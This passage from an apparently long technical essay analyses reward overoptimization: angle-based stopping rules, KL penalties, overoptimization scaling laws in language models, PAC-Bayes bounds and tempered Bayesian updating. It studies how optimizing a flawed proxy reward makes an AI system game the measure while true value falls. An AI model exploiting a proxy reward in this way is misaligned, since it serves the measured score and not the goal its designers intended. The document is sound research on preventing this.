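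They varied the optimization pressure by changing either the weight of an entropy bonus or how strongly the agent favoured actions with high long-run proxy value. More pressure meant a less random policy, not a longer training run. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Drops tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, but the number of states made no significant difference.

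The 19.3% figure applies to randomly drawn rewards. A commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' LessWrong post called uniform sampling of rewards "extremely dubious". The commenter noted that drops are the general case under that assumption, because random vectors in high dimensions are usually almost at right angles. People design their proxies with the goal in mind, so the figure is weak evidence of how often drops occur in practice.

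### The stopping rule

Let θ be the largest angle that the designers think possible between MU and MV (it has no connection with Hansen and Sargent's θ). Suppose a training step moves the occupancy measure some distance at an angle α to MU. The proxy gain per unit of distance is then ‖MU‖·cos α, where ‖MU‖ is the length of MU. A reward falls along the step if its own direction is more than 90° from the step. Some reward within θ of the proxy satisfies this exactly when α + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos α < sin θ. So the agent should stop before the first step for which

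proxy gain / distance moved < sin(θ)·‖MU‖

Everything in this condition except θ can be computed from the proxy and the environment. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

In the square, ‖MU‖ is √5, or 2.24. The proxy rises by 2.24 per unit of distance on the first stretch and by 1 on the second. With θ = 53° the threshold is 1.79, so the agent stops at the turn and keeps a true return of 1.25. If the designers are confident that θ is below 27°, the threshold is less than 1 and the agent goes on to the corner, which is reasonable because every reward that close to the proxy increases with y.

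Karwowski and colleagues conclude that no policy on the path has a higher worst-case true return than the one at the stopping point, provided the gain per unit of distance keeps falling, as it does under steepest ascent. The worst case is taken over all rewards of a fixed length within an angle θ of the proxy, so the stopping rule is a maximin rule.

A better policy may lie off the path. Their Proposition 4 therefore turns the same angle limit into an objective for all policies. Measured from the starting policy, the agent should maximize

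gain in proxy return − tan(θ)·‖MU‖·(distance moved at right angles to MU)

This objective doesn't penalize movement along MU, and it penalizes sideways movement more as θ grows. Any local maximum is also a global one, so an optimizer can't get stuck at an inferior policy. In the square, the turn is again the solution for any θ between 27° and 90°. The objective has the same form as the exact worst case for correlated proxies, with cos θ in place of r. However, the angle weights all state–action pairs equally, while the correlation weights them by how often π0 visits them.

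Proposition 5 limits what stopping can cost. If MU and MV have length 1, the stopped policy's shortfall from the best possible true return is at most

diameter of the polytope − (distance moved)·cos(θ)

The first term is the most that any policy could gain over another, and the second is the true reward already gained on a straight run, though the gain may be smaller after a turn. For the square, the bound is 1.41 − 0.56·0.6 = 1.08, but the actual shortfall at the turn is 0.34. The bound can be much weaker in larger problems because the only general estimate of the diameter is 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ is 0.9.

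### No drops, but large losses

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in the same environments, setting the threshold from the actual angle between the two rewards. True reward never fell before the agent stopped, but the agent often stopped long before it needed to. The table gives the share of true reward lost when the entropy bonus controlled the optimization pressure.

| Environment | Mean loss | Median loss |
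|---|---|---|
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Gridworld | 29% | 21% |
| Gridworld with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Cliff | 44% | 44% |

The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Stopping early raised the final true reward in some runs, by as much as 62%. But on average it lowered the final true reward in every type of environment, because about four in five cases had no drop to prevent. An agent maximizing expected true reward would have done better here by ignoring the rule. Karwowski and colleagues accept this, and recommend the method for situations where avoiding a drop matters much more than performance.

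### Objections and replies

The most obvious difficulty is that designers must know θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest treating θ as a statement of how accurate the proxy is. For a learned reward, designers might estimate it from the learning method and the amount of data. If they can pay experts to judge some behaviour, they can estimate it directly. Overestimating θ only makes the agent stop sooner, so the guarantee still holds. But if θ is too small, the guarantee fails, and in the worst case true reward falls as far as it would without the rule.

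Occupancy measures also take a lot of computation. Engineers can estimate them by running the policy many times, which is noisy, or by solving a system of equations with one unknown for each state–action pair. Exact steepest ascent is feasible only in tiny problems because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so the tests approximated the steepest path with a series of entropy-regularized policies.

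One reader of the LessWrong post expected the rule to stop "so early as to be useless". In a Mario game with a proxy that rewards moving right, the first bit of optimization also makes Mario more likely to fall into a pit, so an agent that must allow for the possibility that the true reward favors falling into pits could never get past the first pit. Another commenter replied that the limit on the angle, θ, excludes rewards so opposed to the proxy. The reply is sound, but it means that the rule's usefulness depends heavily on the choice of θ.

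John Wentworth's more fundamental objection is that maximizing a proxy that is nearly right everywhere does little harm, and the notorious failures happen because the proxy stops tracking the goal at all in some new regime. When the British paid for dead snakes, people farmed snakes, and the number of dead snakes then had nothing to do with what the British wanted. On this view, a rule that assumes a small angle excludes the cases that cause the notorious failures.

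One of the paper's authors largely agreed. The angle counts every state–action pair equally, however rare it is in practice, so two rewards can look alike on ordinary behaviour even when the angle between them is large.

The four-action example shows this. With a single state, MU is each score minus the unweighted average of 2, or (−2, −1, 0, 3). Steepest ascent from π0 takes probability from A and B, in the ratio 2 to 1, and gives it to D. A and B reach zero together, at the policy (0, 0, 0.09, 0.91). The path does not turn before that point, so the rule allows the agent to choose D 91% of the time for any θ below 90°. This is safe only because such a θ implies that D is worth at least 0.33 if the other scores are right. If D's true value is −5, the angle is 143°, even though U and V are positively correlated under π0.

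The result therefore seems useful mainly as a step towards training methods that keep improving the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues sketch a version in which the agent optimizes until the stopping condition is about to hold, then receives a more accurate proxy with a smaller angle bound θ and continues. They prove that this process ends at the best policy for the true reward if θ shrinks to zero over repeated updates. Designers can then use the stopping condition to decide when more information about V is worth getting, which seems a better use of it than ending training for good.

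### Overoptimization curves in language models

Another commenter doubted that training a language model resembles steepest ascent through a polytope of occupancy measures. The evidence for language models is empirical and starts with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true value (the "gold" reward), trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, and then optimized GPT-3 models against those proxies.

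With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

- d·(α − β·d) for best-of-N sampling
- d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, where α determines the early rate of improvement and β determines how soon the decline begins. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at log d = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning. After fitting the first formula to samples of up to 1,000 answers, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted the gold score for samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β for both methods, so they withstood more optimization.

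The experiment also varied the KL penalty. For a given KL divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score, so the extra proxy score was all error. The gold score depended only on the KL divergence, and the penalty just made it level off sooner, much as stopping early would. The Gibbs variational formula explains the higher proxy score, since the penalized policy has the highest expected proxy score of any policy with the same KL divergence.

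Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings. Their training method, PPO, also limits how far the policy moves in each update, so even the runs with no KL penalty were still constrained.

These experiments used models from 2022, but similar curves have appeared since. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, which train no separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, the formula's prediction error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

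The finding about the penalty has held up too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave no reasoning, and used scores from the much larger gpt-oss-120b as the gold measure of quality. The gold score fell in a similar way at every KL weight they tried (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1).

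True value doesn't always rise and then fall as optimization increases. If a proxy overstates every score by the same constant, it ranks answers perfectly, and choosing the best of more samples never hurts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery among the other possible shapes. A rule that always stops after a fixed amount of optimization will therefore sometimes lose gains without avoiding any harm, as happened with Karwowski and colleagues' agents.

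### How much optimization the data support

If the right amount of optimization depends on the proxy, designers need a way to predict it. Accuracy on a fixed test set predicts it poorly. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges to pick the better of two stories, then used them to train story-writing models. They rated the results by Elo, a scale based on pairwise comparisons, with a larger model trained on Reddit votes as the gold judge.

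Training raised one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge from 60% to 83%. The policy trained on its verdicts peaked at a gold rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the untrained judge was at 542. The more accurate judge therefore gave better results if designers stopped at the right moment, but worse results if they continued to step 460. Designers who derived θ from the 83% agreement rate would have had no warning that the benefit depended on when they stopped.

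The amount of preference data is a more promising guide. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. A proxy learns about them from M comparisons, and p is the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that no policy with a KL divergence of at most K can improve expected true reward by more than

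σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit in K is the one given earlier for normal rewards. The other limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The comparisons give no information about other answers, so at best the agent finds the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and that maximum grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving further from π0 can't raise the limit. The designers' KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

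Increasing the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000 roughly doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6. If the achievable gain is proportional to √log M, 500 times as much data raises it by only 40%. In experiments over this range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, √log M explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak gold reward for both best-of-N and Gibbs policies. These results don't establish that the square root is the right form, because log M fit almost as well for the smallest proxy and slightly better when the comparisons were noisy.

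The theorem explains why further optimization eventually stops helping, but not why true reward falls. Its matching lower bound uses a proxy equal to the posterior mean of the true reward, and optimizing a correct posterior mean harder is never harmful. The decline in real experiments must therefore come from differences between a trained reward model and that ideal. With a trained reward model, going past the limit on K has no possible benefit, while the risk continues to grow.

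*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result about capability, which it calls "Goldilocks' law". However little information designers convey about the true reward, optimizing some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes such a proxy does worse than an agent with no information.

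Fresh feedback lets optimization go further before the proxy and the true value diverge. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing optimization into k equal stages, and retraining the reward model between them, adds β·d·log k to the final gold score. Going from one stage to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each round.

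### Stopping and penalties as decision rules

For the exponential-weights rule, stopping early is equivalent to adding a KL penalty. If the rule starts from π0 and the proxy is fixed, it reaches the Gibbs policy with τ = 1/(ηt) after t steps, so choosing when to stop is equivalent to choosing τ.

Other optimizers pass through different policies. In the four-action example, steepest ascent from π0 reaches a policy of about (0.29, 0.15, 0.09, 0.47) when its expected proxy is 2.68, the same as that of the Gibbs policy at τ = 1. Stopping there gives a policy that chooses D more often than the Gibbs policy does and has a KL divergence of 1.50 instead of 1.41. If D's true value is −5, the stopped policy has an expected true value of −2.03, compared with −1.48 for the Gibbs policy.

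In policy-gradient training with one adjustable logit (an unnormalized log-probability) per action, each logit changes in proportion to π(a) times the amount by which U(a) exceeds the current average. Starting from π0, the rates are about 0.14 for B, 0.13 for C and 0.04 for D. The exponential-weights rule raises D's logit fastest, but policy-gradient training at first favours B and C because the agent hardly ever tries D. Stopping early would therefore protect against D, even though the objective contains no term for this protection. The protection is hard to rely on in a neural network, where training on one action also changes the probabilities of others.

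Path dependence also appears in large models. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial model in KL divergence than best-of-N does for the same improvement, and they conclude that KL should not be used to compare different optimizers. Stopping at 10 nats from the initial model therefore allows a different amount of optimization under each method.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two procedures. One periodically replaces the reference policy with the current policy and keeps the penalty τ fixed. The other keeps the original reference and lowers the penalty to τ/i in round i. Each reset multiplies the weights by exp(U/τ) again, so after i rounds both procedures have the same optimum, π0·exp(iU/τ), normalized. In training, the falling penalty did better than a fixed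 penalty without resets, but the resets did better still. The paper's explanation is that resets keep the policy close to behaviour on which the reward model has proved reliable.

The KL penalty and the angle rule also differ in when they start to restrict optimization. A KL penalty applies as soon as the agent's policy departs from π0. The angle rule allows the policy to move any distance in a straight line and restricts it only once its path turns. Which is better depends on what the designers doubt about the proxy. If they think it becomes less reliable with distance from familiar behaviour, as the language-model results suggest, they have reason to penalize distance. If they trust the proxy's general direction everywhere but not its finer trade-offs, the angle rule fits better.

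Either rule fails if its one number is badly wrong. Wang and colleagues call KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a bad proxy can do without repairing the proxy. The same criticism applies to early stopping. Wang and colleagues also point out that some recent large-scale training runs succeeded without a KL penalty, one of them with rewards computed by fixed rules.

The penalized objective defines its policy without reference to the optimizer, so designers can derive the objective from assumptions about the proxy's errors alone. Justifying early stopping also requires an account of how training moves through the space of policies. But designers can use evidence from training, such as worsening outcomes or a new estimate of θ, to decide when to stop, whereas they must choose a fixed τ before seeing this evidence.

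## PAC-Bayes bounds and the Gibbs posterior

Designers who must fix the penalty strength τ before training can at least base it on how much data they have. Learning theory offers a way to do this through *generalization bounds*, which limit how far a sample average can differ from the true average.

Suppose designers score one option on n independent cases, with every score between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the measured average exceeds the true one by more than s is at most exp(−2ns²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for s gives a margin of √(log(1/δ)/(2n)). With 100 cases and δ = 0.05, the designers can be 95% confident that the measured average is at most about 0.12 too high.

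This holds only if the agent picked the option before seeing any scores. If the agent scores M options and takes the best, any of the M averages might be too high by chance. The chance that at least one is too high by s is at most M times the chance for a single option, so log(M/δ) replaces log(1/δ). The margin grows to 0.15 for four options and 0.29 for a million. This is the optimizer's curse again, but the bound needs no prior belief about the true values.

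Alquier gives an example with 100 classifiers and 1,000 test cases. If the best classifier gets 26% of the cases wrong, its true error rate is at most 32.2%, with 95% confidence. The second example is a small neural network with about a million weights, each either +1 or −1, and 10,000 images. The same formula gives an upper bound of about 5.9 on the network's error rate (Alquier prints 13.58, apparently an arithmetic error). Learning theorists call such a bound *vacuous* because an error rate can't exceed 1.

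### One bound for every policy

PAC-Bayes bounds replace log M with the KL divergence from a distribution that the designers fix in advance. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The options can be single actions or whole policies, and the fixed distribution, which learning theorists call the prior, is π0. Let an option's loss be 1 minus its score. In the version that Alquier takes from Olivier Catoni, with probability at least 1 − δ, every π satisfies

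E_π[true loss] ≤ E_π[measured loss] + (KL(π‖π0) + log(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8n)

The designers also fix λ > 0 in advance. Since the inequality holds for every π simultaneously, the agent can choose π after seeing the data.

To prove the bound, let G(a) be the true loss of a fixed option a minus its measured loss. By Hoeffding's lemma, the average of exp(λ·G(a)) over all possible samples is at most exp(λ²/(8n)). The same limit holds after averaging over options drawn from π0, because π0 doesn't depend on the sample. By the Gibbs variational formula, log E_π0[exp(λG)] is at least λ·E_π[G] − KL(π‖π0) for every π. Let W be the largest value of λ·E_π[G] − KL(π‖π0) − λ²/(8n) over all π. Then the average of exp(W) over samples is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality exp(W) exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives the bound.

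Only the measured loss and the KL term depend on π, so the agent minimizes the bound by maximizing its measured score minus KL(π‖π0)/λ. The solution is the Gibbs policy with τ = 1/λ, which statisticians call the *Gibbs posterior*.

The bound also shows how large τ should be. For a given π, the right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(8n·(KL + log(1/δ))), so τ should fall in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 times as much data, τ should be a tenth as large. If π0 gives M options equal probability, the best τ is 1/√(8n·log(M/δ)), which, apart from δ, is also the value the exponential-weights rule reaches after n rounds. The best λ depends on the chosen policy and therefore on the data, so in practice designers can try several values of λ and accept a slightly wider margin for each value they add.

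None of this shows that the Gibbs posterior is the best policy. Alquier proves that when all options are equally likely under π0, taking the option with the lowest measured loss has the same guarantee. The designers also don't need to trust π0, because the bound holds for any distribution they fix in advance. A good choice of π0 makes the best options probable.

### Four actions and 100 evaluations

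To apply this to the four-action example, divide the proxy scores by 5 so that they run from 0 to 1, and suppose that each is an average over the same 100 cases. Another PAC-Bayes bound, which Alquier attributes to Andreas Maurer, leads to a version without λ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average score of every π is at least

E_π[measured score] − √((KL(π‖π0) + log(2√n/δ))/(2n))

| Policy | Measured score | Margin | Guaranteed score |
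|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.11 | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| Always C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Gibbs, τ = 1 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Always D | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

Switching from imitation to always choosing D widens the margin by less than 0.06 but raises the measured score by 0.89. If a uniform distribution replaced π0, the guarantee for D would be even higher, at 0.81.

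The formula for λ also shows that sampling error justifies almost no softness in this example. For D, the best λ is about 78, which corresponds to τ = 0.064 on the original scale from 0 to 5. At that strength, the Gibbs policy practically always chooses D. A value of τ = 1 would be best only if the designers had less than one evaluation.

### Large option spaces

With a language model, sampling error can matter much more. Suppose 100 raters score every possible answer to a question, and the top answer averages a perfect 1. If that answer is several hundred words long, its base probability could easily be as low as exp(−1000). The margin is then 2.24, so the guarantee is vacuous. If the agent instead samples from the top 1% of answers, and these average 0.8, the KL divergence is only 4.6 and the margin is 0.23, which gives a guaranteed score of 0.57. It would take about 9,500 raters to get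 an equally small margin for the single best answer.

This argument supports softness, but it probably overstates the danger. The proof allows each answer's score to be inflated by separate chance errors, even though raters would make nearly the same errors on two answers that differ by a comma.

A good choice of π0 can greatly narrow the margin. Alquier reports that Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks in 2017. Their upper bounds on the error rate for handwritten digits ranged from 16% to 22%, when the actual rate was about 3%. Later researchers built the prior from one part of the data and computed the bound on the rest, which gave a bound of 2.8% when the actual rate was 2%. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) likewise recommends priors based on earlier tasks or recorded behaviour. This supports starting from a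 pretrained model, which already gives good answers a fairly high probability.

The theorem does not yet justify the usual KL penalty on a language model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls the optimum of the penalized objective a Gibbs posterior, and the formula is the same. But a model answers many prompts, so each option in the theorem is a complete rule for answering all of them. If the model draws its answer to each prompt independently, the KL divergences for the separate prompts add up. With one evaluation per prompt, the total grows as fast as n, so the margin never shrinks.

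*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids this by using a prior over changes to the model's parameters that gives more probability to changes with shorter descriptions. For example, a change that takes 1,000 bits to describe adds about 693 to the KL term, so with 100,000 prompts the margin would be about 0.06. Such a bound favours simple changes to the model, which may still change its behaviour a lot.

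### Learning from logged decisions

So far, every option had a score on every case, but a recommendation system records only how users responded to what it recommended. To estimate a new policy's expected reward, analysts multiply each recorded reward by π(a)/π0(a), where π0 is the old system, or *logging policy*. In the four-action example, estimating the value of always choosing D counts each reward from D 100 times, so one lucky outcome can determine the estimate.

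Analysts often limit sampling error by raising any base probability below some threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the estimates for A, B, C and D average 0, 0.2, 0.36 and 0.1. D now ranks below B and C because the old system rarely tried it. Sampling error is a good reason to stay near π0 when the data come from π0.

London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, derived a PAC-Bayes bound for this setting with the logging policy as the prior. The bound leads to a penalty on the squared distance between the new policy's parameters and the logging policy's, with a weight that falls roughly as 1/n. They tested the penalty on two image-labelling tasks. The logging policy, trained on 1,000 labelled images, guessed labels for the rest, and the log recorded only whether each guess was right. The new penalty beat the standard one, which pulls parameters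 towards zero, whenever the logging policy was better than random guessing.

In these experiments the weight was a free parameter. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, object that tuning the weight gives up the guarantee. Tuning is also inconsistent, because it relies on the same unreliable estimates that the penalty is supposed to guard against. They propose optimizing the bound itself, deploying the new policy only if its guaranteed reward exceeds the old policy's, and otherwise collecting more data.

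They tried this at 95% confidence on four datasets, with logging policies ranging from nearly random to nearly deterministic. The best of the new bounds, which accounts for the variance of the estimates, guaranteed an improvement in every setting, while London and Sandler's bound never did. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) also obtained useful guarantees from logged data, but found that the bounds for agents that learn as they act were loose.

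### Noise in the proxy and errors in the proxy

All these guarantees apply to the average of whatever the designers measured. If a company logs clicks, the theorem limits how far the new policy's clicks can fall short of the estimate, but it doesn't show whether users are better off. In the four-action example, if raters consistently overrate D, collecting more ratings makes the designers more confident in an estimate that is still too high.

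Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate the two problems for language models trained on a learned reward. They divide the gap between the measured objective and the true one into three parts:

- *Sampling error* shrinks as the number of evaluation prompts grows. The PAC-Bayes KL term appears only here. Choosing the best of M saved versions of a model, for instance, adds at most log M to it.
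- *Reward shift error* is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution times √(1 + χ²), the same limit as for any reward learned from π0.
- *Clipping error* arises because engineers often cap the log-ratios from which they estimate the KL penalty. If they cap them at 3, an agent that always chooses D pays a penalty of 3τ instead of 4.61τ.

More evaluation prompts do not reduce the second or third part. Suppose D's true value is 0 and the other three scores are right. The root-mean-square error under π0 is then 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited evaluations would remove the sampling error. Subtracting the limit on reward shift would then leave a guaranteed score of 0 for D, 0.11 for the Gibbs policy at τ = 1, and 0.14 for the quantilizer with q = 0.1.

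Soft optimization is worthwhile here for a reason unrelated to n, so designers who lowered τ in proportion to 1/√n would remove a protection they still needed.

### Setting q from measured proxy quality

Jeremy Gillen's post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) proposes to bridge this gap by applying a generalization bound to the proxy's quality instead of its average. The agent has a probability distribution over the true value of each option. Its *surprise* at an option is minus the logarithm of the probability density that it gave to the option's true value. Designers check the agent's beliefs on ordinary behaviour and obtain a limit B on its average surprise under π0. If no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under π0, then

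E_π[surprise] + C ≤ (B + C)/q

where C is a constant that keeps the left-hand side from being negative. The agent considers every true value function that satisfies this limit and picks the policy with the best worst case. With a limit on the proxy's average error, as in Taylor's theorem, the best policy is a quantilizer. With the limit on surprise it can differ, because the agent may also avoid the very top options if their values are too uncertain.

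The four-action example shows how checks could determine q. Suppose the proxy never underrates an action, no hidden loss exceeds 10 on the original scale, and the designers check the true values of decisions drawn from π0. After 100 checks without an error, they can be 95% confident that the average hidden loss k is at most 0.30, so the best choice is q = 0.4. After 230 checks without an error, the upper bound is 0.13 and q = 0.1 is best. After 1,000, it is just under 0.03, and the agent may always choose D. By then the designers would have checked D about ten times. If a hidden loss could reach 1,000, they would need 100 times as many checks.

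Loose bounds would make the agent much more cautious than necessary. Gillen cites a theoretical error bound of about 16% for an image classifier with an estimated error of 1.8%, and uses similarly loose bounds in the post's simulations. Gillen concedes that the method will strongly limit an agent's capabilities until people can teach it their values much more accurately.

One commenter objected that almost any regularization method is optimal for some worst-case problem, which is the same objection raised against the KL penalty's adversary. Gillen replied that this worst-case problem depends on a quantity designers can measure instead of guess. That is an advantage over choosing τ or q by hand, but someone still has to find the true value of the sampled decisions, which isn't possible when people can't evaluate the outcomes.

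The more serious objection is that optimization changes the distribution for which the designers proved their bound. Dividing by q accounts for this change, but only for situations that also occur under π0, a limitation the earlier guarantees share. Gillen acknowledges that in new situations the agent has to rely on prior assumptions about how closely they resemble familiar ones.

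## Tempered Bayesian updating as an analogue of soft optimization

The Gibbs posterior looks like Bayes' rule with an adjustable exponent on the likelihood. Some statisticians who doubt their model use such an exponent to learn less from data than they would under Bayes' rule. If that is rational, it may be a precedent for optimizing an uncertain proxy less strongly.

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, which is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data. A *tempered posterior* first raises the likelihood to a power η:

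posterior ∝ prior · likelihood^η

At η = 1, tempered updating is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at η = 0 the prior never changes. As η grows without limit, all the probability goes to the hypothesis that fits the data best.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90 times in 100 flips, and every bias was equally likely beforehand. The ordinary posterior for the chance of heads has a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Tempering with η = 0.1 changes these to 0.83 and 0.10, as if the coin had landed heads nine times in ten flips.

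A *generalized posterior* replaces the log-likelihood with the negative of a loss, so each hypothesis gets the weight prior · exp(−η · total loss). For example, someone estimating a median income can use the distance between each candidate median and each observed income as the loss, without modelling how incomes are distributed.

### Why the form is exponential

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, argue that anyone who updates beliefs through a loss must use this formula. Their main requirement is that updating on one observation and then another gives the same result as updating on both at once, with the losses added. They also require that:

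- ruling out some hypotheses before the update has the same effect as ruling them out afterwards;
- a constant loss changes nothing;
- adding a constant to every loss has no effect;
- a greater loss leads to a lower probability.

The argument is short when written in odds, as in *A Definition of Conditional Probability with Non-Stochastic Information*. Suppose two hypotheses have the same loss and a third has a loss lower by l. The update leaves the odds between the first two unchanged, so it must multiply the odds of each against the third by the same factor g(l), whatever those odds were. Two updates with loss differences l and h must give the same result as one update with difference l + h, so g(l + h) = g(l)·g(h). The only decreasing functions with this property are exp(−η·l) for some η > 0.

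The argument doesn't determine η, because the scale of a loss is arbitrary. An earlier version, *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013), lists several ways to set η, such as asking how many observations the prior is worth, and recommends none over the others. When the loss is a negative log-likelihood, Bissiri and colleagues use η = 1 even if the model is wrong, so a smaller η needs a separate justification.

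### When full updating goes wrong

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that ordinary updating can do badly in a standard regression problem. For about half of the data points, they generated the outcome by adding up four variables, each multiplied by 0.1, plus normally distributed noise. The other points were "easy", with every variable and the outcome exactly zero. The statistician doesn't know how many variables matter, so they average over linear models that use between 0 and 50 of them. All the models assume that the noise is equally large everywhere. The easy points violate this assumption because they have no noise, even though they lie exactly on the correct four-variable formula.

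Ordinary Bayesian updating performed excellently without easy points, but favoured models with far too many variables when they were included. In a longer 2014 report, Grünwald and van Ommen found that its average squared error over roughly the first 100 observations was about three times the lowest possible. It eventually recovered, but took longer when 100 variables were available.

The failure occurs because a mixture of bad models can have a low *log-loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a prediction gave to the actual outcome. In the earlier coin example, the agent flips a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, a 25% and a 75% chance of heads. Each hypothesis has an average log-loss of 0.84 per flip, but an even mixture predicts 50% and has a log-loss of only 0.69. In the regression, the mixture of complicated models was very confident at the easy points, which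 lowered its log-loss enough to outweigh poor predictions elsewhere. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. For any single model with a given noise level, a lower log-loss means a smaller squared error, but this doesn't hold for mixtures, so log-loss fails here much as an overoptimized proxy does.

Their remedy, *SafeBayes*, chooses η from the data. It tries values from 1 down to 1/256. For each η, it goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the earlier points, and records the log-loss on the next point, averaged over single models drawn from that posterior. It then keeps the η with the lowest total. Scoring models individually removes the advantage a mixture gets from averaging their predictions, so the coin agent's even mixture would score 0.84 instead of 0.69.

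SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary updating when the models were right and far better when the models were wrong. In a version of the experiment with polynomial curves, it chose an η of about 0.4. Standard Bayesian methods for choosing η failed because they score each η by the log-loss of the mixture and tend to pick a value near 1.

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the design to produce the problem, but it persisted on a smaller scale when the easy points varied slightly. They cite later work in which SafeBayes did substantially better than ordinary updating on several real data sets, though they acknowledge in their supplementary material that SafeBayes cannot handle every kind of misspecification.

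### Setting η from a tolerance for error

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, derive η from a statement of how wrong the data might be. Ordinary updating conditions on the exact data. They condition instead on the data being close, in KL divergence, to data that the model really did generate. They treat the allowed distance as uncertain, with a mean of 1/α. The result is the *coarsened posterior*, which is approximately a tempered posterior with

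η = α/(α + n)

Suppose someone wants to know whether a coin is fair, but expects recording errors to shift the share of heads by about 0.02. Near one half, a shift of ε corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2ε², so α = 1/(2·0.02²) = 1,250. With 100 flips, η is 0.93, and with 100,000 it is 0.012.

The prior assigns probability one half to the coin being fair and spreads the rest evenly over all biases. If 51% of 100,000 flips are heads, the ordinary posterior probability that the coin is fair is about one in two million, but the coarsened posterior probability is 96%. If 56% are heads, the coarsened probability falls to 0.4%, because the departure from 50% is well beyond the tolerance.

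However many flips there are, they never count as more than 1,250. With a large sample, this is equivalent to dividing the average log-likelihood by a constant τ = 1/α. Unlike shrinkage and PAC-Bayes bounds, the coarsened posterior gives a reason for softness that persists as data accumulate, because more data of the same kind can't remove a systematic error. Miller and Dunson concede that if the error is smaller than expected, the posterior stays more uncertain than it needs to be.

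### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

The formulas for the tempered posterior and the Gibbs policy match term by term:

| Updating beliefs | Soft optimization |
|---|---|
| Prior over hypotheses | Base distribution π0 over actions |
| Log-likelihood | Proxy score U |
| Exponent η | 1/τ |
| Tempered posterior | Gibbs policy |
| η = 0 keeps the prior | Very large τ gives imitation |
| Very large η picks the best-fitting hypothesis | τ near zero picks the highest-scoring action |

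Korbak and colleagues consider training with a KL penalty to be a form of Bayesian inference, not just similar to it. In their view, the pretrained language model is a prior over texts, exp(U/τ) is the evidence from the reward, and the training is *variational inference*, a search for the trainable model closest to the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof, which uses the same algebra as the derivation of the Gibbs policy. The Bayesian view distinguishes choosing the wrong target distribution from approximating the right one badly. It also covers methods that need no training, such as drawing texts from the model and rejecting the unacceptable ones.

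Suppose, as in rejection sampling, that a judge sees actions drawn from π0 and accepts D every time, C 5% of the time, B 1.8% and A 0.7%. These rates are proportional to exp(U), so the accepted actions follow the Gibbs policy at τ = 1, and 42% of them are D. The Gibbs policy is therefore the correct Bayesian posterior for which action was drawn, given that the judge accepted it. But the designers made up this judge. A judge at τ = 2 would accept A 8% of the time, and no observation shows which judge is right.

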